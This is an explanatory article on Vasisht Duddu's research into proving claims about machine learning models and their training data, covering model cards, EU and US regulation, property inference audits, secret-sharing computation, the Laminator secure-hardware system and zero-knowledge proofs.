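# Vasisht Duddu's work on verifiable claims about machine learning models

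## What model makers claim, and what the law asks them to show

Suppose a company sells a machine learning model that ranks job applicants. The company says that half of the people in the model's training data, the records it learned from, are women. A regulator wants to check this, because a model that learned mostly from men's careers may rank women badly. The company would rather not hand over the records, which contain personal details and were expensive to collect.

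Vasisht Duddu, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, works on ways for such a company to prove its claim without revealing the data. With various co-authors, Duddu has developed a check on the make-up of training data, then Laminator, which uses secure hardware to sign a model's documentation, and PAL*M, which extends the hardware method to large language models.

### Model cards and datasheets

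A claim like the company's belongs in a model card or a datasheet. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They suggested nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that may change the model's performance (such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph), metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They wanted results for each group of people as well as an overall score. Their sample card for a smile detector gives error rates by age and gender. When the detector labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

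Mitchell and colleagues thought a card should ideally describe the training data as fully as the test data, but they expected that some companies would have to keep the training data private. In that case they asked only for "basic details about the distributions over groups in the data", such as the share of women. Outsiders cannot check such a figure when the data are private. The paper's other sample card, for a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is, lists the training data as proprietary. It mentions online forums as a source but gives no breakdown by group.

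A datasheet is the equivalent document for a dataset. Timnit Gebru, who also co-wrote the model card paper, proposed it with other colleagues. According to *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), a datasheet covers where the raw data came from, how they were cleaned and labelled, what the dataset is for, and which demographic groups it contains in what proportions. The paper also proposes a similar document, an "inference card", for a single output of a model. Google and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, have adopted model cards, and Hugging Face also uses datasheets, which it calls dataset cards.

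The company that trains or sells the model writes these documents, and a reader has to take its word. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They doubted that cards would soon be standardised enough to rule out misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as well. A company might publish a wrong figure in good faith if it counts the women in its data, then removes faulty records without updating the count. Deliberate falsification is also possible, as the firm Mithril Security demonstrated in 2023 with PoisonGPT, a tampered language model that it placed on Hugging Face. In the slides *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu cites this as an example of false claims about a model.

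Hugging Face offers a partial remedy. As Duddu and colleagues described the service in 2024, a model's maker can submit the model, and Hugging Face computes some of the metrics itself and signs the result. The reader then relies on Hugging Face instead of the maker. This works for a test score but not for the share of women in a confidential dataset, because the maker would have to disclose the dataset to Hugging Face first. The service also cannot confirm how the maker trained the model, for example whether it used differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. A customer who later queries the model over the internet has no assurance that the answer came from the model that Hugging Face tested.

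### From signatures to property attestation

In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024) introduced the term ML property attestation for the missing method, a technical way for one party to prove to another that a stated property of a model, its data or its use holds. The prover, here the company, makes the claim, and the verifier, which may be a regulator or a prospective customer, checks it. The share of women is a distributional property, meaning a statistic of a dataset. If 5,000 of 10,000 records describe women, its value is 0.5. Both parties know in advance what value the verifier requires, and the attestation must establish whether the training data meet that requirement.

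Much of the later work rests on four tools from computer security. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one record in a dataset changes its hash, so a verifier who has the original hash can detect the change by computing it again. A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A signature doesn't make a statement true, so a company's signature on its own model card would tell readers only that the company wrote it. Hugging Face's signature is stronger evidence because Hugging Face ran the test.

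A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. A company can run a program there on its own machine and with its own data, but cannot interfere with the calculation. Remote attestation lets a distant party check which program ran. The hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash, and the manufacturer, such as Intel, vouches for the signing key. A verifier who knows what the program with that hash does can then draw conclusions about its output. In the opening case, the program would count the women, and the regulator would receive the result, a hash of the dataset and a signature without seeing the records.

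The phrase "property attestation" comes from trusted computing, the branch of computer security that developed this kind of hardware. In that field, remote attestation had meant reporting exactly which software a machine was running. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed in 2004 that a machine's owner should be able to prove that the machine has a given property, such as meeting a security requirement, without listing its software. Duddu and co-authors apply this idea to models, so the verifier learns that the data have the required make-up without getting an inventory of them.

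### The legal texts

Duddu and colleagues cited two legal texts, both drafts at the time, to show that regulators would want such proofs. The European one is Article 10(3) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The article applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. Its final wording, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors" and to have "appropriate statistical properties", including with regard to the people on whom the system will be used.

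The article contains no numbers, and what is appropriate depends on the system's purpose and on where and in what setting it is used. A dataset that is half women may be right for a model that ranks job applicants but would make no sense for one that reads mammograms. The final text also allows a company to meet the requirement through a combination of datasets, so a proof about one dataset may not be enough to show whether the company complies. An attestation can show that the share of women in a dataset is 0.5, but someone else has to decide whether that is the share the law requires.

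No company has to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 10(3) unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. For most systems on the market before those dates, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

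The American text, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, is still a bill. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, dates the first version to 2019. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the current version, the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), on 25 June 2025, and the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) announced a companion bill in the House on 19 September. LegiScan's *US SB2164* (2025) and *US HB5511* (2025) list no action on either bill after referral to committee. Both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

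The U.S. Senate bill would make large companies assess the automated systems behind important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, credit or housing. They would have to document "the representativeness of the dataset and how this factor was measured", but would not routinely have to show that part to anyone. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce the law, would get a yearly summary report, and a public database would contain even less. In the summary, a company would have to state how and when it obtained its data, why it used them, and what alternatives it explored. It would not have to report on representativeness, although it could volunteer this and the FTC could add items that it considers essential for consumer protection. The rest of the assessment could stay inside the company unless the FTC used its ordinary investigative powers.

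Duddu and co-authors observed that the drafts did not yet specify technical mechanisms for checking compliance, and the later versions do not either. Under the AI Act, the ordinary evidence is technical documentation, which the company writes itself and which must demonstrate that the system complies. An authority that reads only this documentation is in much the same position as the reader of a model card, although the law provides for penalties. The Senate bill mentions "secure data enclaves" and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result from inputs they keep secret. It presents both as privacy measures whose use a company should assess, not as ways to prove anything to a regulator.

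### What regulators can already see

The case for confidential proof assumes that the prover cannot simply show the verifier the data. Duddu and colleagues write that doing so may not be legally or commercially viable, because training data can be sensitive or valuable. This assumption is weak when the verifier is a European regulator. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, "full access" to the training, validation and testing datasets. The authorities get only the access they need for their work, and are bound by confidentiality rules afterwards. Source code is better protected than data. To see it, an authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient.

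The Digital Omnibus extends these powers to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. With some exceptions, the office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can issue binding demands for data, enter business premises and copy records. Companies that supply false information face fines. In the opening case, a European regulator could therefore ask for the records and count the women in them.

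Article 74 gives no access to customers, rejected applicants or the general public, so the argument from secrecy is much stronger for them. It is also stronger in the United States, where even the proposed law would leave the figures on representativeness out of the standard report to the FTC.

Even if a regulator has full access, a dishonest company could train its model on one dataset and show the regulator another, better balanced one. Counting the women in that second dataset would not show that the company trained the model on it. Duddu and co-authors note that companies can manipulate plain disclosure in this way, and their cryptographic scheme requires the proof to cover the training as well as the count. A regulator could have the company retrain the model under supervision, but this would be very expensive for a large model.

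Duddu's slides do not discuss Article 74, but they contain the beginnings of a reply to it. They describe the benefit of attestation as "proactive demonstration of compliance without manual inspection by agencies". The company would prove its claim before anyone asks, and officials would check a signature instead of going through a dataset. This argument is about labour and timing, so it holds even where the regulator has every right to see the data. It is hard to say how much labour attestation would save, because the slides give no figure for the cost of inspection, and officials would still have to examine whatever a computed statistic cannot capture, such as whether the company obtained the records lawfully. Under Recital 67, one of the explanatory passages that precede the act's articles, companies can meet the data requirements with the help of third parties that offer certified compliance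 services, including verification of "data set integrity". A service based on attestation might qualify, but the recital does not mention the technique.

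## 2023 to 2024: proving the make-up of training data without revealing it

Duddu's first method for proving such a claim appeared as a preprint in 2023. Duddu, Anudeep Das and N. Asokan developed it at Waterloo with Nora Khayata, Hossein Yalame and Thomas Schneider of the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany. ESORICS, a European conference on computer security, accepted the paper in April 2024, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at ESORICS'24* (2024).

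Duddu and colleagues set four requirements for an attestation. It must keep the training data confidential. It must be effective, with few false acceptances (untrue claims that pass) and few false rejections (true claims that fail). It must be robust, so that false acceptances stay rare when the prover cheats. It must also be efficient enough in computing time and data traffic to be practical. The group developed a statistical method that is efficient but often wrong and a cryptographic one that is accurate but slow, and then combined them.

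### A privacy attack as an audit

The statistical method comes from research on privacy. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, depend on the training data, so someone who studies a model can sometimes work out facts about data they have never seen. In a property inference attack, the attacker tries to work out a statistic about the data, such as the share of women. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, described the attack as a guessing game. A trainer picks one of two datasets at random, say one with 50% women and one with 20%, and trains a model on it. The attacker, who knows the two options, examines the model and guesses which dataset the trainer used. An attacker who guessed at random would be right half the time.

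The attacker trains many "shadow models", some on data with 50% women and some on data with 20%. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights, and applies it to the trainer's model.

In the group's audit, the verifier takes the attacker's place with the consent of the prover, who shares the model but not the training data. The verifier starts with its own dataset about the same population, draws samples with different shares of women, and trains shadow models on each. The classifier's task is harder than in the attack because it must distinguish the required proportion from all others, not just from one known alternative. It uses only the weights of the model's first layer, which Suri and Evans had earlier identified as the most revealing.

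Preparation takes little computing time. The group trained 1,000 shadow models in 50 minutes to 3 hours, depending on the dataset, on a single Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI work. Training ten classifiers took between 6 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. The verifier does this preparation once and can then check many provers.

The method assumes that the verifier's data and the prover's data come from the same population. This was true in the experiments because the group split each public dataset between the two parties. A regulator checking a hiring model would need its own large collection of comparable applications, with each applicant's gender recorded. If the company's applicants also differed from the regulator's in age or occupation, the classifier might respond to that difference instead, a case the experiments do not cover.

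Attackers usually also need to know what type of model they are attacking. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested this on census data. Their attack identified the right dataset 86.9% of the time when the shadow models had a similar learning capacity to the target, and 72.7% when they did not. This is less of a problem for an audit, since a cooperating company can say what type of model it uses.

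Duddu and colleagues also assume that the verifier can see the weights. They consider this natural for a buyer and reasonable for a regulator trusted to follow the procedure. It is less plausible for a customer who only pays to send queries to a model. But the verifier may not need the weights. Suri and colleagues developed an attack that compares the target model's answers with those of shadow models, and it beat the weight-reading attack in most of their settings. It was correct 89.8% of the time when choosing whether census data contained 50% or 20% women, against 78.6% for the weight-reading attack. They tested it only on choices between two known proportions, so it is unclear how well it would work in an audit.

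### How often true claims pass

The group used three public datasets. BONEAGE contains X-rays of hands, and the model predicts whether the patient is above or below a certain age. ARXIV is a network of citations between computer science papers, and the model predicts each paper's subject. CENSUS contains records of individuals, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The group used CENSUS twice, to check the share of women (CENSUS-S) and the share of white people (CENSUS-R). The table shows how often true claims pass if the verifier lets 5% of false claims pass.

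| Dataset | Property | Lowest value tested | Middle value | Highest value tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BONEAGE | Share of female patients | 96% pass (at 20%) | 53% pass (at 50%) | 95% pass (at 80%) |
| ARXIV | Average citation links per paper | 100% pass (at 9) | 78% pass (at 13) | 100% pass (at 17) |
| CENSUS-S | Share of women | 100% pass (at 0%) | 13% pass (at 50%) | 100% pass (at 100%) |
| CENSUS-R | Share of white people | 100% pass (at 0%) | 10% pass (at 50%) | 100% pass (at 100%) |

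The check works well for extreme proportions, but a regulator is more likely to ask about those near the middle. On CENSUS-S, 87% of companies that truthfully claimed 50% women would fail. A pass would also be weak evidence, because if equal numbers of honest and dishonest companies applied, 5 of every 18 that passed would be dishonest.

Even these figures come from a relaxed test. The classifier could not reliably separate neighbouring proportions, so for middle values the group also accepted the proportions ten points to either side. A pass at "50%" therefore means 40%, 50% or 60%. Suri and colleagues help explain why finer distinctions are hard. An attacker needs about as much information as 3 records drawn at random from the training data to tell 50% women from 90% with 95% accuracy, but the equivalent of about 84 records to tell 50% from 51%. On census data, the weight-reading attack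 extracted the equivalent of only 3.5 records on average.

The 5% false acceptance rate is also an average over all the wrong proportions tested. A company's false claim of 50% women is probably more likely to be accepted if the real share is 30% than if it is zero, but the group does not give a separate rate for each proportion.

A dishonest prover can also tamper with a model to deceive the classifier. Tampered models fooled the original classifier in most of the ARXIV and BONEAGE settings. The group then retrained the classifier on examples that included tampered models. The false acceptance rate for such models fell to zero on ARXIV and to 2% or less on BONEAGE, except with 60% female patients, where it was 25%. On CENSUS it stayed above 5% in most settings and reached 35%. The group concludes that the method meets the robustness requirement, but the CENSUS figures don't support this.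 Retraining also reduced the share of honest provers' claims that passed, from 53% to 43% on BONEAGE with 50% female patients.

Researchers have since applied property inference to language models. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested it on models further trained on conversations between patients and doctors. In one attack, they have the model write patients' messages, label each as coming from a man or a woman, and use the share of women to estimate the share among patients in the training data. They regard this as a threat to confidentiality. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) reports that alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour to people's preferences, offers some protection. Any such protection would also make it harder for an auditor to estimate the share of women.

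### Counting and retraining on secret shares

The cryptographic method calculates the proportion directly from the data, so it makes no statistical errors. It relies on secret sharing. To share the number 37 between two servers, the prover can pick a random number below 100, say 81, for the first server and give 56 to the second. The sum is 137, and its last two digits are 37. The real scheme uses a much larger range than 100. Neither server can learn anything from its share alone, but the two can still calculate together. Suppose a column of the dataset has a 1 for each woman and a 0 for each man. Each server adds up its shares of that column, and the two totals combined give the number of women.

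This is a form of secure two-party computation. The servers compare the count with the required value, still in shares. Each then sends its share of the answer to the verifier, who combines the two shares to get a "yes" or "no". On BONEAGE this took 1.3 seconds.

The servers also train a model on the same shares, starting from initial weights that the prover supplies, to tie the count to a model. The verifier receives the finished model. Using the same shares stops the prover from switching datasets between the count and the training, but the prover can still submit the wrong dataset. Duddu and colleagues do not regard that as a problem, because the new model has then learned from data with the required proportion. The proof therefore applies to the retrained model and not to the one the company already had.

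To connect the two, the group assumes that the company shares its training settings and that retraining produces a model equivalent to the original. The verifier can check that both models give equal outputs on any inputs it chooses. Agreement on a sample doesn't prove that the models agree on every input, and an honest company could fail the comparison if small rounding differences changed the training. A customer could avoid the problem by using the retrained model, and a regulator could require the company to use it too.

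The prover and the verifier could in principle run the computation themselves, with one share each, but the efficient protocols are safe only if both follow the rules. The answer is a single bit split into two shares, so a prover who knows that the data fall short could flip its own share to turn a "no" into a "yes". Protocols that withstand such cheating exist, but the group considered them too inefficient. Two servers run by different companies therefore do the computation, and the prover has no further role after sending the shares.

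Both parties must then trust the servers to follow the protocol, and the prover must trust them not to pool their shares, which would reveal the training data. The group argues that data protection law would forbid the two companies running the servers from sharing the data with each other, and cites a Mozilla system for collecting usage statistics as a practical example of such outsourcing. Relying on two service providers may not be an obvious improvement for a company that is reluctant to show its records to a regulator.

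Retraining takes the most time and data traffic. For one prover, it took 1,367 seconds (about 23 minutes) and 229 gigabytes of data traffic on BONEAGE, 1,081 seconds and 874 gigabytes on CENSUS-R, and 2,110 seconds and 1,438 gigabytes on CENSUS-S. The models are very small. The CENSUS model has hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and the BONEAGE model is a three-layer network on top of an existing image model. The group could not test the method on ARXIV because the software it used could not securely train models on networks of citations.

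Duddu and colleagues considered TEEs but decided against them, partly because every prover and verifier would need one. They also judged zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, too computationally demanding for training. They later used TEEs in Laminator. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs that cover the make-up of the data, but *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs of training as computationally demanding and some of them as limited to tiny models.

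### Appeals and spot checks

The group's third method, the hybrid, runs the classifier on every company and uses cryptography for only some of them. The verifier first decides which kind of error to keep low.

One option is to fix false acceptances at 5%. Companies that pass have nothing more to do, and a company that fails can appeal, in which case the servers settle the matter. Every honest company can therefore pass in the end. The group assumes that dishonest companies won't appeal, since they would lose. The expected cost per company is:

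(probability of using the classifier × its cost) + (probability of an appeal × cost of the cryptographic check)

Every company goes through the classifier, so the first probability is 1. The group still drops the first term because running the classifier takes comparatively few resources.

Suppose 100 honest companies claim 50% female patients on BONEAGE. The original classifier passes 53, and the other 47 appeal. At 1,367 seconds each, the appeals take about 18 hours, compared with 38 hours if all 100 companies used cryptography. The hybrid, however, uses the classifier that the group retrained to resist tampering. It passes only 43 companies, and the 57 appeals take about 22 hours. On CENSUS-S at 50%, 86 of 100 companies would have to appeal, and the total would fall only from 59 hours to 50. The saving is much larger at extreme percentages, such as 20% on BONEAGE, where only 3 companies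 would appeal.

This version has no second check on companies that pass, so a tampered model that gets past the classifier stays approved. The other option addresses this by running the cryptographic check on a random selection of the companies that passed. The verifier sets the false rejection rate at 5% and allows no appeals. The expected overhead per company is the probability of a spot check times the overhead of the cryptographic check.

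Many more dishonest companies pass the first stage under this option. At 50%, the retrained classifier accepts 41% of untrue claims on BONEAGE and 82% on CENSUS-S. The group models how many of these spot checks would catch with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. With 100 honest and 100 dishonest companies on CENSUS-S, 177 would pass the classifier. Checking half of those would take about 52 hours and, on average, catch half of the false acceptances, leaving about 41 dishonest companies with approval. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which is a large part of the value of random inspections. A company that faced a heavy fine might not lie if it had an even chance of being caught.

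### Outside audits and fairness

All three methods need the company's cooperation. Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022), in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts*, designed an audit for researchers and journalists working without that cooperation. The auditor queries the model and uses shadow models trained on representative data to look for unusual differences between groups. In an experiment with census data, they set the audit to raise a false alarm for 10% of models with balanced training data. It detected 98% of the models trained only on men, 80% of those trained on 90% men, and 15% of those trained on 60% men, which is little better than the false alarm rate.

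Duddu and colleagues write that this audit is not effective or robust enough for attestation and tests only for departures from an even split. Their own classifier is also weak near an even split, so their scheme's main advantage is the cryptographic check, which an outside auditor cannot run.

Juarez and colleagues also measured how accurate the models were for each group. Their income model trained only on men was about as accurate for women (78.7%) as for men (79.0%). The one trained on data that was 60% men was more accurate for women, at 80.2% against 75.9%. But a drug-dose model trained only on white patients had a mean squared error almost six times as high for Asian patients. They conclude that underrepresentation is "neither necessary nor sufficient for an accuracy disparity".

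Duddu and colleagues agree that a dataset with the right proportions does not make a model fair. Checking fairness requires a separate test of the model's predictions, such as whether false positives are equally common in each group, and the result depends on the data used for the test. The researchers still call the right proportions a prerequisite for fairness, and cite evidence that biased datasets tend to produce less fair models. That tendency does not make the right proportions a prerequisite, and the census results are a counterexample, at least for accuracy. Conversely, a hiring dataset in which half of the records describe women can still contain past decisions that favoured men, and a model can learn that preference from them.

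## 2024 to 2025: Laminator and documentation signed by secure hardware

In the two-party computation from 2023, the servers had to retrain the model for every check, so giving proof to fifty customers could take fifty training runs. Duddu and Asokan looked for a method that needed less computation with Oskari Järvinen and Lachlan Gunn of Aalto University in Finland. Their 2024 poster, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, outlined one based on secure hardware, which became Laminator. The full paper appeared in June 2025 at CODASPY, a data security conference held in Pittsburgh.

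### Why hardware

Other researchers had already tried to show how a company trained a model. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning" in 2021. In this method, the company saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between one copy and the next. A verifier repeats the training between a few of these copies and checks that the results are close to the saved ones. The verifier cannot require an exact match, because the same training run gives slightly different results on different machines. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan cites two papers, from 2022 and 2023, that describe ways to forge a record that passes the check.

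Zero-knowledge proofs are much harder to forge, but generating them was slow. Duddu and colleagues wrote that generating a proof for each epoch (one pass through the training data) was inefficient and limited the approach to simple models. According to Asokan's slides, proving one training step of a neural network took about 15 minutes, and a training run can take thousands of steps.

A TEE runs an ordinary program and adds a signature at the end. In Laminator, only the prover needs a TEE, which removes one of the group's objections from 2023. Any number of verifiers can check the same signature, and checking it takes little time on any computer.

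### From a Python script to a signed card

Laminator uses Intel SGX (Software Guard Extensions), a TEE in some Intel processors. SGX protects a single program and its memory, which together form an "enclave". The program in a Laminator enclave is a measurer, a Python script that computes a property using standard machine learning software. A tool called Gramine lets these scripts run unmodified in an enclave.

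Suppose the measurer counts the women in a dataset.

1. Gramine hashes the script and every other file that the enclave uses, and SGX includes these hashes in a single fingerprint of the enclave.
2. The measurer reads the dataset into protected memory and hashes it in the same pass. If it hashed the file first and read it again later, the company could swap the file in between.
3. The measurer counts the women and writes the result as a fragment of a card, a few lines of structured text that identify the data by their hash.
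4. The hardware signs a hash of this fragment together with the enclave's fingerprint. Intel calls the signed statement a "quote".

The verifier first checks that the quote comes from genuine Intel hardware and matches the fragment. It also looks up the fingerprint in a list of approved measurers, because a company could write a script that prints "50% women" whatever the data, run it in a genuine enclave and get a genuine quote. The list also has a template for the claims each measurer can be used to make, so a script approved for counting women can't be used to claim that a model is accurate. An outside endorser is supposed to approve the measurers, but in the prototype the list is part of the verifier's code. Finally, the verifier merges all the fragments about a model into a model card in Hugging Face's format.

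Attesting a new property requires writing a new script and having it endorsed, but not changing the verifier's software. Zero-knowledge proofs are less flexible. The prover must first rewrite a computation as algebraic equations, which is awkward for some neural network functions (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

### The attestations

Duddu and colleagues describe six kinds of attestation.

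| Attestation | What the enclave does | What the signature ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | Computes a statistic of the training data | Dataset and statistic |
| Training | Trains the model | Dataset, training settings, model design and finished model |
| Accuracy | Runs the model on test data and counts correct answers | Model, test data and score |
| Fairness | Compares the model's results for different groups | Model, test data and fairness measure |
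| Robustness | Alters test data to mislead the model, then measures accuracy | Model, altered test data and score |
| Single output | Runs the model on one input | Input, model and output |

The distribution can be for the whole dataset or for part of it, such as the share of women among applicants whom the company hired. For fairness, the paper's example is the gap between two groups in how often the model gives a particular answer:

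|P(rejected, given a woman) − P(rejected, given a man)|

If a hiring model rejects 80% of women and 70% of men, the value is 0.10, the difference between the two rates. A company could attest a different measure, such as the gap in error rates. To test robustness, the enclave creates the altered test data itself and keeps the size of the changes within a stated limit, so the company cannot supply easy examples.

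The training attestation works only if training takes place inside the enclave. A company that has already trained its model elsewhere would have to train it again, although every verifier could then use the attestation from that one run.

The attestation for a single output supports what the group calls an inference card. A model card describes a model in general, but a rejected applicant may want to know where one score came from. An inference card ties that score to the model and input that produced it, so the company cannot alter the score unnoticed or later deny having given it. The group calls model cards, datasheets and inference cards collectively "ML property cards".

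### Tracing one output back to the data

An attestation is rarely useful on its own. An attestation that a dataset is half women does not show that any model was trained on it, and an attestation for a single output does not show whether the model performs well. The 2024 poster by Duddu and colleagues described how to combine attestations into one statement about an output, the model that produced it, the model's training data and its test score.

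Suppose a hiring model gives an applicant a score of 62, and the company supplies four quotes and a certificate with it. The codes below stand for hashes, which are much longer in practice.

| Statement | Who or what vouches for it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| The score came from this model | Inference enclave | Input e05b, model 7c1e, output 91f2 |
| The model was trained on this dataset | Training enclave | Model 7c1e, dataset a94b |
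| Half of the records describe women | Dataset enclave | Dataset a94b, share 0.50 |
| The model is 88% accurate | Metric enclave | Model 7c1e, test set 30d8, accuracy 0.88 |
| The test set is suitable for hiring | Trusted certifier | Test set 30d8 |

The applicant hashes the application and the score and checks that the results are e05b and 91f2. The model's hash, 7c1e, links the score to the training run and the accuracy test. The dataset's hash, a94b, links the training run to the share of women. The test set's hash, 30d8, links the accuracy figure to the certificate. If the company had counted the women in one dataset and trained the model on another, the second and third rows would have different dataset hashes, and the share of women would not be linked to the training run. The applicant can check all this without seeing the model's weights or anyone else's record.

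### What attestation cost in the experiments

The group tested Laminator on an Intel server processor with three public datasets. CENSUS has 48,842 records for predicting income, UTKFACE has about 23,700 small photographs for predicting whether a person is under 30, and IMDB has 50,000 film reviews for predicting whether the reviewer liked the film. The group trained a smaller and a larger model on each dataset, with sizes ranging from about 12,000 to 14.7 million parameters (weights). The reported times are averages of five runs, or of 100 runs for single outputs. Overhead is the time for hashing and signing as a percentage of the time for everything else.

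| Attestation | CENSUS | UTKFACE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | 0.36% | 2.05% | Not tested |
| Training | 0.21% to 0.32% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Accuracy | 0.31% to 0.35% | Under 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| Single output | 369% to 3,955% | 40% to 55% | 55% to 82% |

Producing the hardware signature took 17 to 32 milliseconds regardless of model size. Hashing time grew with file size and reached about 1.1 seconds for 100 megabytes of photographs.

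The overhead percentages are low partly because the rest of the work was slow. On CENSUS, preparing the data took 9.9 seconds and counting the records by sex took 4 milliseconds, so hashing and signing (36 milliseconds) took longer than the count. Training was slower still because the enclave used a CPU instead of a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. The smaller UTKFACE model, with 9 million parameters, took more than five hours to train, and the larger IMDB model, with only 2 million, took 59 hours. If a machine could train that UTKFACE model in five minutes, the same 1.18 seconds of hashing and signing would still add only about 0.4%. The percentages also exclude the time to start an enclave, which was 32 to 36 seconds in the poster's prototype.

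A small model, however, can produce a single output in less time than the hardware needs to sign. The smaller CENSUS model took 0.75 milliseconds, including loading, and attestation added 29.67 milliseconds. A company can reduce the added time per output by attesting many outputs for the same client together. In the poster's prototype, classifying 100 images took 70 milliseconds and proving the classifications took 6.6 milliseconds.

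The other remedy is for the enclave to create its own signing key when it starts. The hardware attests that key once, and the enclave then signs each answer in software. The paper reports an overhead of 0.17% to 1.17% for this method, and Asokan repeats those figures, but they are too low by a factor of 100. In the paper's own timings, the method adds 0.88 milliseconds to 0.75 for the smaller CENSUS model (117%) and 17.13 milliseconds to 101.05 for the larger IMDB model (17%).

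Much of the remaining overhead comes from hashing the model again for each answer. For the larger UTKFACE model, hashing took about 97 of the 102 milliseconds. A running service could keep the model in protected memory and hash it only once, which should lower the overhead per answer.

### Zero-knowledge proofs then and now

The argument that hardware is faster dates from 2024, and zero-knowledge proofs have improved a great deal since, mainly for single outputs. Asokan's figure of about 13 minutes for an output from a large language model comes from zkLLM, a 2024 system. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM took 803 seconds for a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) with a 13-billion-parameter model, or 0.39 seconds per token.

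Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, more than 40 times zkLLM's speed, although on a newer GPU. The model has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion per token, so the work per token is roughly comparable to zkLLM's. By default, a proof covers a passage of 1,024 tokens and confirms only the token that follows it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

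Solberg's system, Sable, takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. It is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

These proofs still take far longer than the computation they cover. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same tokens, and Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary processing. Both systems also prove the output of a version of the model rewritten in whole numbers. A company would have to serve its customers that version, which can be less accurate. Sable's version has 8.3% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Song proposes checking random samples of the ordinary computation instead, but at the default settings a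 company could skip almost half of the work and still pass.

Proofs of training remain much further behind. Xia and colleagues tested a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model fixed. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, they report that proving each step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports 17 to 31 seconds per step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take at least 47 hours to prove, though anyone could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

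In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical with current techniques to prove every training step of a large language model. They instead prove the finished model's score on a test, much like Laminator's accuracy attestation. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

Hardware therefore still has a very large advantage for training. For single outputs, a customer who does not want to rely on Intel now has a workable alternative, but it requires several dozen times as much computation.

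### What a valid signature leaves open

Even if the hardware is secure, a quote, like a zero-knowledge proof, shows only that a particular program ran on particular data and produced a particular result.

The program itself may be wrong. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, where an attestation can confirm that a company used a program for private training, but not that the program provides the intended privacy. Such programs have had bugs. Someone has to read the code before endorsing it, and the verifier has to trust that person's judgement.

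The data may be wrong too. If the company guessed the entries in a gender column from first names, or invented female applicants to bring the share up to half, a measurer could count the entries correctly and the claim would still be false. Duddu and colleagues leave such questions to trusted certifiers, and suggest Hugging Face and the research institute CIFAR. This works well for public datasets, including standard test sets, because the certifier can examine them. For a confidential training set, the certifier would have to inspect the records or how the company collected them. The company would then be showing its data to an outsider after all, although one inspection could serve every later verifier.

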